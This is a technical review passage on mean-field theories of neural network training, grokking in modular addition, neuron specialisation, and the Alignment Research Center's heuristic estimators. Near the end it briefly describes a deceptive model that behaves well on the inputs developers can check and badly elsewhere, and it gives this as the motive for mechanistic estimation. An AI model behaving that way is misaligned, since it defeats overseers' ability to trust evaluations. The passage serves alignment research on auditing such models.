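where β is one over the noise temperature, Ψ now includes the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Since Ψ itself depends on ρ, this is a self-consistency equation like m = tanh(bm) for the magnet. The magnet has two stable solutions at low temperature, whereas Mei and colleagues prove that this equation has only one. Training converges to it in a time that does not depend on the number of neurons but may grow exponentially with D.

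### Deep networks and the loop of kernels

Hanin names two obstacles to extending this approach to deeper networks. With several hidden layers, the number of weights attached to each neuron grows with the width, so the space of possible weights has no fixed size. Neighbouring layers also share weights, because each weight connects a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next. Bordelon and Pehlevan avoid both problems by describing a neuron through its signals on the training examples instead of its weights. Their method, dynamical mean-field theory, comes from the physics of disordered magnets.

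Each layer has two kernels that serve as order parameters. The feature kernel Φ measures how similar the layer's activations are for each pair of examples. The gradient kernel G measures the similarity of the backpropagated signals, which describe how the output would respond to a change in each neuron. Both kernels cover pairs of training times as well as pairs of examples.

The calculation starts with a guess for all these kernels throughout training. The guess determines how the network's outputs change, and so the errors at each moment. It also determines the statistics of the signals that reach a neuron from the layers below and above. One can then sample many neurons, let each learn from those signals and errors, and average the products of their responses to get new kernels. If these match the guess, the problem is solved. Otherwise, they become the next guess. Repeatedly computing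 tanh(bm) solves the magnet in the same way, with one number in place of the kernels.

In symbols, let h(x, t) be a neuron's summed input for example x at time t, and let z(x, t) be the signal that returns to it from above. Write g = φ′(h)z, and let Δ be the label minus the output. A neuron in a given layer follows

h(x, t) = u(x, t) + γ ∫ Σ [A + Δ(x′, s) Φ₋(x, t; x′, s)] g(x′, s) ds,

z(x, t) = r(x, t) + γ ∫ Σ [B + Δ(x′, s) G₊(x, t; x′, s)] φ(h(x′, s)) ds.

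The sums run over the training examples x′ and the integrals over all earlier times s. Φ₋ is the feature kernel of the layer below and G₊ the gradient kernel of the layer above. The terms u and r are random Gaussian signals with covariances Φ₋ and G₊, and they represent the initial weights. The other terms are what the neuron has learned so far. Averaging over neurons closes the loop:

Φ(x, t; x′, s) = ⟨φ(h(x, t)) φ(h(x′, s))⟩ and G(x, t; x′, s) = ⟨g(x, t) g(x′, s)⟩.

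The outputs follow from the tangent kernel, which sums each layer's Φ times the next layer's G. If γ is zero, h equals u, and the feature kernels reduce to the fixed kernels that each layer passes to the next.

The theory needs two further averages, A and B, because the same weights carry activations forwards and gradients backwards, which makes the two kinds of signal dependent. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that leaving A and B out, as earlier theories did, works well when γ is small or training has just begun, but fails later. In a linear network with five hidden layers of width 1,000, trained on 100 examples at γ = 1, the full equations followed the true learning curve, while the fixed-kernel theory, the theory without A and B, and a first-order correction in γ² all departed from it.

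The main nonlinear test used a tanh network with three hidden layers and ten images from CIFAR-10. At width 2,500, the predicted distributions of the neurons' summed inputs matched the measured ones at the start and end of training. The predicted and measured kernels agreed almost perfectly from a width of about 500. A separate experiment, on all the boats and planes in the dataset, tested a consequence of the equations without solving them, namely that networks of different widths should learn alike if γ is the same. Convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels had nearly the same test error and kernel changes throughout training.

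Greg Yang and Edward Hu had earlier derived the same infinite-width limit by another method, in a scaling that also helps practitioners reuse learning rates across network widths. Bordelon and Pehlevan's derivation is not fully rigorous. According to Hanin, proving that the limiting equations have well-behaved solutions and making the step that leads to these equations rigorous are important open problems.

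### Independent neurons with shared jobs

These theories treat the neurons of a layer as independent draws from one distribution, but only once the kernels are given. The kernels capture how the neurons work together, so the independence does not rule out computations that require such cooperation, as most interesting ones do.

The Curie-Weiss magnet has the same property. At b = 1.5 its magnetisation is +0.86 or −0.86, each with probability one half. If the sign is unknown, the spins are strongly correlated, since the average product of any two is about 0.86², or 0.74. Once the sign is known, the correlation almost disappears, because one spin helps to predict another only by indicating the sign of the magnetisation.

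Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher at Principles of Intelligence, pictures each neuron as having a job. The weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on their two jobs. For example, in a network that computes "(p or q) and (r or s)" from four true-or-false inputs, half of the neurons in the first hidden layer might have the job "p or q" and the other half "r or s". A neuron in the next layer with the job "and" has positive weights, on average, from both groups. If the first hidden layer has 10,000 neurons, each group has 5,000, and averaging over a group reduces independent noise of size 1 in each neuron to about 0.014.

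No neuron in this layer matters individually, and given the list of jobs, the details of one neuron provide no information about another. But the network fails if either group is removed. The jobs also form a graph with three nodes and two connections. A network in which every neuron connects to every other may therefore have a circuit explanation if the circuit's parts are groups of neurons.

Real populations of neurons need not fall into separate groups, so the exact theory replaces the jobs in this picture with kernels and distributions. The equations may also have several solutions, as they do for the magnet. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) treats the general infinite-width limit as a mixture of such solutions and proves its estimates separately within each. The picture requires many neurons per job to average over, so it does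 not apply to specialisation, where a single neuron carries a job.

### What a network of infinite width can learn

Vaintrob and Hänni show that, for one class of problems, infinite width gives a network no abilities that real networks lack. The inputs are strings of d bits, and the target assigns each string a number between −1 and 1. They study how the required resources grow with d. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of d, such as d³, and computer scientists treat faster growth as impractical. For d = 100, d³ is a million, while 2^d is about 10³⁰.

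The learner is Bayesian, with independent Gaussian priors on the weights. It reweights each possible network by a factor exp(−Nβ × training error), where β controls how strongly errors count, and draws a network from the resulting distribution. It has learned the target if the expected error over all possible inputs is close to zero.

By the theorem, three conditions on a target are equivalent at any fixed depth: (1) it is learnable from polynomially many examples at infinite width, (2) it is learnable from polynomially many examples at some polynomial width, and (3) some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes it with an error that tends to zero.

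Parity shows what this adds to the fixed-feature theory, in which learning the parity of 21 bits takes hundreds of thousands of examples. One hidden layer of 21 neurons can compute it. The k-th neuron outputs 1 if at least k of the bits are ones and 0 otherwise, and the network alternately adds and subtracts these outputs. Three ones give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and two ones give 1 − 1 = 0. For d bits this takes d neurons, so parity meets the condition, and a Bayesian learner in the mean-field limit needs only polynomially many examples. The theorem does not give a practical number of examples for 21 bits.

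The proof measures the difficulty of a target by the probability that a network with random weights computes it to a given accuracy. For a network of width N, this probability is about e^(−Ns), where s does not depend on N. Vaintrob and Hänni call s, the negative log-probability per neuron, the reduced entropy. The proof uses cloning to show that s is small whenever a small network can do the task, and subsampling to show the converse.

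### Cloning a small network

Cloning turns a narrow network into a wide one that computes the same function. For example, a layer might have two neurons whose incoming weights form a table W with rows (3, 1) and (−1, 2). If the activations in the layer below are 1 and 2, the two neurons' summed inputs are 3 + 2 = 5 and −1 + 4 = 3.

Arranging four copies of W in a 2 by 2 block and dividing every weight by 2 doubles the width. The new table has the rows (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1, −0.5, 1), each occurring twice. The layer below now has activations 1, 2, 1, 2. The summed inputs are still 1.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 5 and −0.5 + 2 − 0.5 + 2 = 3, each occurring twice. The sum of the squared weights also stays the same, because each of the four copies contributes a quarter of the original 9 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 15.

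The same works for any k. Replacing each weight with a k by k block of copies, each divided by k, gives k² times as many weights with squares 1/k² as large, so the sum of their squares is unchanged. The output averages over k copies of every neuron, which gives the same average as before. Vaintrob and Hänni put a factor of 1/√N in front of their hidden weights, so in their notation the copies are divided by √k.

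The copies need not be exact, which matters because exact copies would have probability zero among random networks. Changing the first row above to (1.8, 0.5, 1.2, 0.5) still gives 5, since the two altered weights multiply the same activation. Only the average weight from each group of clones matters, and the differences within a group can remain random. If the small network has width 20 and takes 20 input bits, the construction constrains about 41 numbers per neuron (20 group averages, 20 first-layer weights and one output weight). The other directions are unconstrained, however wide the network is. The constraints on each neuron therefore depend only on the small network, which is why s stays small.

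### Subsampling a wide network

Subsampling picks a limited number of neurons from the infinite population. The output is an average over the last hidden layer, so sampling that layer resembles an opinion poll. Suppose each neuron contributes between −1 and 1, and the sample average must be within 0.1 of the full one. For 20 bits there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. A standard bound for averages of independent bounded variables shows that about 3,800 random neurons achieve this accuracy on all of them at once, with probability 99%. For 40 bits there are about a million times more inputs, but about 6,600 neurons suffice.

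Earlier layers are harder because the surviving neurons have lost most of their inputs. Vaintrob and Hänni rebuild the missing connections by splitting each layer's kernel into strong and weak patterns. The kernel's eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so at most 100 patterns can have an eigenvalue of 0.01 or more. Training may have shaped the strong patterns in detail, and the construction reproduces them from the sampled neurons. It replaces each neuron's signal in the weak patterns with fresh random noise that has the right covariance. The resulting error is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue cutoff between strong and weak patterns. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues similarly replaced the weak patterns of a fixed kernel with noise, but Vaintrob and Hänni's kernel depends on the labels.

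The resulting small network agrees with the infinitely wide one on every input, to any chosen accuracy. This also extends the proof to unseen data. At a given precision there is a limited number of different small networks, so one that fits enough random examples is unlikely to be badly wrong on other inputs.

### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem concerns Bayesian learning, but people train networks by gradient descent. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that an ordinary training algorithm finds the networks their learner would sample. A target can therefore be learnable in their sense even if gradient descent would take far too long to learn it.

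The theorem requires a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU but not a capped version of it. It also requires the inputs to be uniformly random bit strings, which are very unlike text or photographs. It compares infinite width only with some polynomial width. Widths between the two need a separate argument, which the authors leave to a companion paper.

Depth is the most restrictive condition. The bounds are polynomial for any fixed depth, but the exponent is proportional to the depth, so they grow exponentially with depth. If the base were 100 and the exponent equal to the depth, the bound would be 10,000 for two layers and 10²⁰ for ten. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that their constants are practical. The theorem is evidence that the mean-field limit is sensible to study, but it gives no error estimate for a particular network.

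It also does not establish that a trained network works the same way as its infinite counterpart. Subsampling produces one small network that matches the infinite one, but other small networks may compute the same function in different ways. Experiments are needed to determine whether training tends to find similar mechanisms at different widths.

### Whether the description grows with the data

Even if the theory is right, its description of a network may be too large for anyone to grasp. Hanin points out that in dynamical mean-field theory, the list of signals that describes a neuron grows in proportion to the number of training examples. The kernels grow faster, since they compare every pair of examples at every pair of times. For P examples and T time steps, Bordelon and Pehlevan use tables with PT rows and PT columns, and the computing time is proportional to P³T³. With ten examples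 and 100 time steps, a table has a million entries, four times the number of weights between two layers of width 500.

The theory also assumes that the dataset stays fixed while the width goes to infinity. Hanin considers this unsatisfactory because feature learning is most interesting when the model and the dataset grow together. Theorists have solved that case only for deep linear networks.

A large table can still have a short description. Suppose that a layer has two jobs, with shares p₁ and p₂ of the neurons and activations c₁(x) and c₂(x). Its feature kernel is then

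Φ(x, x′) = p₁c₁(x)c₁(x′) + p₂c₂(x)c₂(x′).

For a thousand examples, 2,000 activations and two shares determine the whole table. But a table of this size can contain up to a thousand independent patterns, and dynamical mean-field theory alone does not keep the number of patterns low.

For learnable targets, the theorem of Vaintrob and Hänni limits the number of strong patterns to at most one over the cutoff, which depends on the target and the required accuracy. Once there are enough examples to learn the target, further examples need not add new jobs. The limit is loose, however, because the cutoff is the square of the ratio of the permitted error to a polynomial factor. A permitted error of 0.1 and a factor of 100 would give a cutoff of one in a million and allow up to a million strong patterns.

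Counting jobs can also overstate the difficulty. In the task with two Gaussian clouds, Mei and colleagues found that, for a range of spreads, the best arrangement has weight vectors of the same length pointing equally in all directions. If each direction counts as a separate job, there are infinitely many, but because the task is symmetric, a single length describes them all.

Without such a symmetry, the length of the description depends on the task. The mean-field limit removes the repetition of having many neurons per job, but it does not simplify the task. With 20 jobs per layer, 400 average weights connect one layer to the next, whatever the width. With 10,000 jobs per layer, there would be 100 million average weights, as many as the weights between two ordinary layers of width 10,000.

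## Experiments on small trained networks

These theories are easiest to test on small networks trained on known tasks, because researchers can train hundreds of them and already know what a correct solution looks like. The strictest test would be to solve the theory first and then check whether trained networks contain what it predicts. The best-studied task is addition modulo a prime, which has both a circuit explanation and a mean-field one.

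### How trained networks add

Addition modulo a prime p is addition on a clock with p hours. For p = 23, 15 + 12 gives 4. There are only p² pairs of numbers, so researchers can train a network on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. Small networks often reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs long before they can handle the test pairs, and then improve on the test pairs quite suddenly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

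Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that had learned to add modulo 113. According to the summary in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network represents each number by waves and combines them with trigonometric identities. For two numbers a and b, its score for a possible answer c is a sum of terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

over a fixed set of frequencies k. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) puts their number at three to eight. Every term equals 1 at the right answer. A single frequency would hardly separate that answer from the others, since for k = 1 the next number already scores 0.998. With several frequencies, the waves all peak together only at the right answer.

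In a network with one hidden layer, the mechanism relies on averaging over neurons. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained ReLU networks with 512 hidden neurons on all pairs modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency. Its incoming weights follow cos(ωa + s), where ω = 2πk/p and s is a shift that differs from neuron to neuron. Its outgoing weights follow cos(ωc + 2s), with twice the shift. The arithmetic is simplest for neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU. Such a neuron computes

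(cos(ωa + s) + cos(ωb + s))² = 2 cos²(ω(a − b)/2) (1 + cos(ω(a + b) + 2s)).

Multiplying this by the outgoing weight gives one term that does not depend on s and several that do. The shifts cover the circle evenly, so averaging over all neurons with the same frequency cancels the terms that depend on s and leaves

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The 512 neurons are divided among 11 frequencies, about 47 neurons per frequency. He and colleagues compare the averaging to a majority vote among noisy voters. The circuit's parts are populations of neurons, as in Vaintrob's picture of neurons with jobs.

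The factor in front of the last formula depends on a − b, which makes the result slightly wrong. If all 11 frequencies are equally strong, the network still picks the right answer for 3 + 5, which is 8. The total score is 5.25 at 8, about 2.4 at 6 and 10 (twice each input), and −0.5 everywhere else.

Other networks add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues studied transformers that add modulo 59. Attention is the component of a transformer that combines information from different positions. When attention is trainable, the transformer can multiply the two numbers' waves directly, which they call the Clock algorithm. When attention is fixed, the transformer averages the waves instead, and the signal's strength depends on a − b, as in the formula above. This is the Pizza algorithm. Small changes in the design switch a network from one algorithm to the other.

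Finding Fourier waves in a network therefore does not show which algorithm it uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) constructed an artificial table of scores for each algorithm and found that each algorithm's formulas explain 81% of the variance in the other's table, so an aggregate measure of how well waves fit a network can be high for both.

### The mean-field account of modular addition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, used mean-field theory to calculate when such waves should appear. Their network has one hidden layer of N squaring neurons, and the training set contains all p² pairs. Gradient descent, with a penalty on large weights and added random noise of variance v, runs until the weights reach an equilibrium distribution. This training is equivalent to Bayesian learning from noisy labels.

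The order parameter is the strength of a given wave in a neuron's incoming weights. Adding 1 to every a only relabels the answers, and this symmetry makes waves the natural coordinates. Multiplying all numbers by the same factor turns one frequency into another, so the theory treats all frequencies alike. These symmetries reduce the self-consistency equations to a single equation with one unknown, the fraction r of the target that the average network does not reproduce.

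Let A be the squared amplitude of one wave in a neuron's weights, with the same value for both input numbers. The probability of A is then proportional to exp(−pC(A)), where

C(A) = A − ur²A² + gA³/3.

The first term is the ordinary penalty on large weights. The second favours waves that reduce the error, and u is proportional to p²/(Nv²) for a given scale of output weights. The third is an extra penalty of strength g that stops the second term from driving the weights to infinity.

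C is zero at A = 0, where the neuron does not carry the wave. If u is large enough, C has a second minimum at large A. Neurons start to carry the wave when the second minimum becomes as low as the first, which happens at ur² = √(4g/3). The order parameter then jumps to a large value, whereas the magnetisation of the Curie-Weiss magnet grows gradually from zero. Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition, as when vapour condenses into water.

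Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel solved the equation numerically for p = 401 and 1,000 neurons, and found three phases as the noise falls:

- Above v ≈ 0.227, practically no neuron carries a wave and r stays at 1. (Setting r = 1 in the condition above gives v ≈ 0.24, close to the numerical result.)
- Between 0.227 and 0.175, neurons with and without a given wave coexist, like droplets in vapour. Each neuron that adopts the wave reduces the error, which makes the wave less useful to the others. This feedback keeps the two minima almost equally low, and r falls gradually to about 0.7.
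- Below 0.175, the minimum at A = 0 becomes negligible.

In this calculation, the training set contains every pair, and the network switches from memorising to generalising when the noise is lowered. The calculation therefore does not predict how much data the switch requires. It gives a data requirement only for the fixed-feature limit, where the kernel gives equal weight to (p − 1)² patterns, so the network needs on the order of p² examples. For p = 401, there are 160,000 patterns and 160,801 pairs in the full table, so the network would have to see nearly all of the pairs.

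Vaintrob and Greenspan (2026), in *Mean field sequence*, describe the result more strongly, as a complete explanation of modular addition. They say it predicts the fraction of data at which the switch occurs and that experiments confirm it very precisely. But Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel compared their solution with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov, whose networks had cosine-shaped weights like those in the theory, and did not train networks on modular addition themselves.

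The comparison also leaves out how many frequencies each neuron carries. The extra penalty acts on each frequency separately, so the frequencies in a neuron are independent of one another. Taken literally, the theory implies that below v = 0.175 nearly every neuron carries nearly all 200 frequencies. In the networks He and colleagues trained, each neuron has one frequency, which they attribute to competition between frequencies during training. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel report qualitatively similar phases with a more natural penalty, but they needed a further approximation to analyse it.

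### The fit to trained networks

The numerical test in the same paper uses an easier target. Each input consists of 150 random numbers, and the label is the sum of a linear and a cubic function of the input's component along one hidden direction, as in Ringel's earlier example. The order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's incoming weights and the hidden direction. It stays near 0 if the weights have not aligned with that direction and is near 1 or −1 if they have.

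According to the theory, the minima near 1 and −1 become as low as the one at 0 when

u = n²q/(v²dN)

reaches 30.2. Here n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, N the width and q the variance scale of the output weights. With 3,000 examples, 700 neurons and the value of q used in the experiment, this happens at v = 0.18. Only the ratio n/v matters in this theory, so it does predict an amount of data for the switch: at v = 0.12, for example, the network should need 2,000 examples.

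Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. As the networks and datasets grew, a sharp transition developed around v = 0.18, where the networks began to learn the cubic part. The distribution of overlaps, pooled over 140,000 neurons at width 700, agreed well with the predicted curve on both sides of the transition, even for rare values. The agreement was worst near the transition, as expected for finite networks. A fixed kernel would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part, so learning features reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of more than 100.

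This is the strongest quantitative success among these experiments, because the theory gives both the location of the switch and the full distribution of neurons. But it assumes so much data that training and test error are the same, so it cannot capture grokking, in which test error falls later than training error. The delay appeared in a separate experiment with only 600 examples. Networks of width 700 had neurons in the new minima, and their test error dropped sharply late in training. At width 2,800 the new minima were absent. The theory explains why narrower networks do better here, since u increases as N falls, but it does not predict when the drop occurs.

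### Training single neurons against a finished network

Vaintrob and Greenspan tested self-consistency without solving any equations. They trained a wide network with two inputs and one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron has two incoming weights, so one can plot it as a point in a plane, and the trained neurons formed a cloud shaped like a clover leaf. They then froze this network and trained 2,048 new neurons, each separately and from its own random starting point, to fit the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. The new neurons formed the same clover leaf, and a network assembled from them had an error similar to the original network's.

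A control experiment repeated the procedure with the wrong background, a network closer to the fixed-feature regime, to test whether single neurons would reproduce any network they were trained against. The new neurons did not line up with the background neurons. Similarly, the magnet's self-consistency equation returns a magnetisation unchanged only if that magnetisation is a solution.

The experiment supports the central assumption of mean-field theory, that a neuron responds only to the combined effect of the others. However, the evidence is limited because it consists of plots without numerical values for the error and comes from the most favourable setting possible. In a network with one hidden layer, the neurons influence one another only through the shared error, whereas neurons in a deeper network also depend on signals from neighbouring layers. The background also came from training,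 so the experiment did not test whether a theory could predict the clover leaf in advance.

### How many neurons specialise

Self-consistency equations become hard to solve for more complicated networks, so Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, calculate only how the required number of examples grows with the size of the network and its input. They start from the probability that a network with random weights matches the target. For a Bayesian learner, the number of examples must be at least roughly proportional to the negative logarithm of this probability, a quantity closely related to the reduced entropy of Vaintrob and Hänni. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel estimate this quantity by comparing the ways in which random weights could produce a match. In the lazy pattern, neurons keep their random distribution. In others, neurons vary more strongly along a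 useful direction, or a few of them specialise in a useful feature.

Consider a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of N neurons, and a cubic target along a hidden direction. Aligning one neuron with this direction has a cost of about d. If M neurons align, the output must also amplify the signal from M neurons among N, at a cost of about N/M. The total cost is

Md + N/M,

which is smallest at M = √(N/d). With 100 inputs and 10,000 neurons, ten neurons specialise and the cost is about 2,000. If no neurons specialise, it is about d³, or a million. These costs leave out constant factors, so they predict how the number of examples grows and not the number itself.

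In trained networks, the number of specialised neurons grew in proportion to √(N/d), as predicted. The number of examples needed to learn the target grew in proportion to d, as the formula implies when the width grows with the input. But Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel used a weak criterion for learning, counting the target as learned once the network's output contained a tenth of it. By the same arithmetic, the specialised pattern is favoured until √(Nd) exceeds d³, when fixed-feature behaviour should return. For 100 inputs, this happens at a width of around ten billion.

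Specialisation is a problem for any theory that averages over a layer. In the example, the network can lose ten random neurons out of 10,000 with almost no change, but it cannot compute the cubic function without the ten specialised ones. An average over ten independent neurons also has a typical relative error of about 30%, compared with 1% for 10,000. For the cubic target, the averages improve in wider networks because more neurons specialise. But in a ReLU network that learns parity, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel found that the number of specialised neurons stays finite as the width grows, so extra width does not improve the averages. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so one neuron can provide a large share of the signal. The theorem of Vaintrob and Hänni excludes activation functions with unlimited output.

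With two hidden layers, the theory predicts that the mechanism can depend on the width. A few second-layer neurons may specialise in the hidden direction while the first layer stays random, or a few first-layer neurons may specialise in it while every second-layer neuron aligns slightly with the cubic function. The table gives the approximate penalty for each pattern, ignoring constant factors, for 100 inputs and 10,000 second-layer neurons.

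| First-layer width | Both layers random | Second layer specialises | First layer specialises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,200 |

The favoured pattern of specialisation changes as the first layer gets wider. In experiments that varied only the first layer's width, the number of specialised neurons in that layer initially grew as the cube root of the width, as predicted. Beyond a certain width, neurons in the second layer specialised instead, and the first layer became nearly random again. Two networks that differ only in width can therefore compute the same function in different layers, so a mechanism found at one width may not exist at another.

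Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel also tested an attention layer on a cubic target. The theory predicts that the number of examples needed grows as the square root of the input length, so a sequence four times as long needs twice as many examples. After they rescaled the number of examples by the predicted amount, the learning curves for different lengths fell onto one curve.

The rules for how features pass from layer to layer are heuristic and do not yet cover superposition, in which many features share the same neurons. The lower bound on the number of examples can become uninformative when a network overfits.

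### Ordinary training

Like the theorem of Vaintrob and Hänni, the theories of Ringel and his co-authors assume Bayesian training. Ringel defends the assumption partly because the equilibrium is much easier to calculate than the path towards it. He also cites evidence that ordinary training is roughly Bayesian. For modular addition, the final features do not seem to depend on whether a network groks or learns steadily. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found Fourier waves in both kinds of network, concentrated to a similar degree on single frequencies.

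*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the order in which Fourier waves appear during training, which an equilibrium theory cannot do. It develops a theory of gradient descent from very small initial weights. In this theory, all neurons start out dormant, with weights too small to affect the output, and each slowly turns towards whatever reduces the remaining error most. When one grows large enough to affect the output, the error drops, the active neurons readjust, and the process repeats with the smaller error. For squaring neurons that learn modular addition, the theory predicts that the network acquires Fourier waves one after another, in decreasing order of their coefficients.

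Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained networks on some of the pairs (a, b) modulo 31 and tracked an aggregate quantity, the share of the variation in the hidden activations that depends only on a + b. In 20 networks with 512 ReLU neurons, this share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy on unseen pairs climbed from zero to above 90%. Even an ideal network of squaring neurons reaches only 0.4. The training loss varied by less than 8% over the same period, so it barely reflected the change. The share behaves much like an order parameter, although it rises gradually and the networks used an unusual training rule. Computing it requires knowing in advance that the answer depends on a + b.

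### Whether the theory would have revealed the mechanism

Vaintrob and Greenspan argue that mean-field analysis would have provided the modular addition mechanism "for free" if Nanda and colleagues had never found it. This cannot be confirmed from the history, because Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel knew the work of Nanda and colleagues and took their set-up from Gromov, who had already written down a solution with cosine-shaped weights.

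The theory's equations would have led a theorist to part of the mechanism. The symmetry of the task suggests Fourier waves, and the theory shows that neurons adopt them suddenly, with equal strength for both input numbers and with random shifts. But the network adds correctly because each neuron's outgoing shift is twice its incoming shift, and the theory leaves this relation out because it averages over the outgoing weights. A theorist who knew the incoming weights could have recovered the relation with a further calculation, by working out which outgoing weights best fit the target.

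These explanations relied heavily on the theorist's knowledge of the task, namely the symmetry of modular addition and the hidden direction that defines the order parameter for the cubic target. Nobody has comparable knowledge of most of what a language model learns. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel suggest looking for outlying neurons along the strongest patterns in a layer's kernel, which one can compute without knowing the task, but they offer this only as a possible use of their theory.

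## How to estimate one network's average behaviour from its weights

The mean-field theories predict what trained networks will look like from a known task, but an auditor usually starts with a finished network and may know little about the structure of its tasks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, is developing algorithms for this situation. These algorithms use the weights of one network and a description of its inputs to calculate its average output over those inputs without running it.

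The standard method is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling works on any network, but its error shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of runs, so each further decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many runs. It also gives almost no information about behaviour too rare to turn up in the sample.

### Assuming independence until a reason appears

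*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the reasoning behind ARC's algorithms. Its first example is an estimate of how many pairs of whole numbers x and x + 2, with x up to N, are both prime. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If x being prime and x + 2 being prime are independent events, the probability of both is about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and all other known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

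For the pairs x and x + 1, the first guess is the same, but it is completely wrong. One of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair in which both numbers are prime. The guess comes from a heuristic argument, in which every step is ordinary deduction except the assumption of independence, which we keep until someone finds a reason to revise it.

The same thing happens in logical circuits. Christiano and colleagues describe a small circuit with three random input bits, whose output is 1 when two intermediate bits differ. Each intermediate bit is 1 with probability 3/8. The two bits share an input and differ with probability 0.25, but treating them as independent would give an estimate of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 0.47.

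A third example shows the connection with mean-field theory. Fifteen balls start on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving in a random direction. Describing them all takes 60 numbers, and their joint distribution soon becomes too complicated to work with. If the balls are independent, a single distribution over one ball's position and velocity is enough, and the same calculation would work for 10²⁰ gas molecules without taking any longer. Within 20 seconds, each ball is almost equally likely to be on either half of the table.

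The calculation leaves out the rare case where all the balls start out moving almost exactly parallel to the dividing line, in separate lanes, so that they never collide and never leave the left half. This case accounts for most of the small imbalance that remains at late times. It is left out because, under the independence assumption, every pair of balls has a fresh chance to collide at each moment.

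Christiano and colleagues want a general algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes any quantity and any set of such arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have, such as never giving a negative estimate for something provably positive, and they know of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes the further principle that an estimator should estimate its own error as zero. Even an ideal estimator would sometimes become less accurate after taking a valid argument into account. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the first guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, and the original guess was closer.

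### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference from sampling with a question about prime factors. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 scores +1 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. The question is what the average score is for the numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion.

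Suppose we check 1,000 of the 2³⁰ numbers at random, and 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. Sampling divides this total by the 1,000 numbers checked and estimates an average of 0.04. The mechanistic estimate divides it by all 2³⁰ numbers, which gives about 0.00000004. This method treats each score as equally likely to be +1 or −1, independently of the others, so the guess for every unchecked number is 0. Checking a number replaces the guess for that number and leaves the other guesses unchanged.

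If the scores behave like independent coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero. The mechanistic estimate is then about a thousand times closer to it than the sampling estimate, whose typical error is 0.03. But if 52% of the numbers scored +1, the mechanistic estimate would miss almost all of that excess until someone supplied the reason for it.

Mathematicians have long known that the average tends to zero. ARC described the independence claim as unproven but a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis implies that the sum of the scores over the first n numbers grows hardly faster than √n, as a sum of coin flips would, which is what matters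 for the estimate. It does not make the scores independent in every respect.

A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the structure of the system, without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. The same rule applies to the parts of a network, so a mechanistic method may not infer from 100 sampled inputs that two neurons are correlated in general. The method may still choose at random which cases to examine, as in the example above. But averaging over a fixed list of random-looking inputs is not mechanistic, because it relies on the assumption that other inputs resemble those on the list. ARC acknowledges that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

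ARC insists on this rule because developers train models to look good on the inputs they can check. A deceptive model could behave well on all of those inputs and badly elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues add that one can learn from a sample average that a behaviour has some cause, but not what the cause is. Sampling a deliberately scrambled program is as easy as sampling a readable one.

### Describing a layer by its cumulants

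ARC's main algorithm, cumulant propagation, applies this reasoning to a neural network one layer at a time. In the earlier example, M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)), the weights are known and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so each layer's activations have a joint distribution. Nobody can write down this distribution exactly for a wide network, so the algorithm keeps only its first few cumulants.

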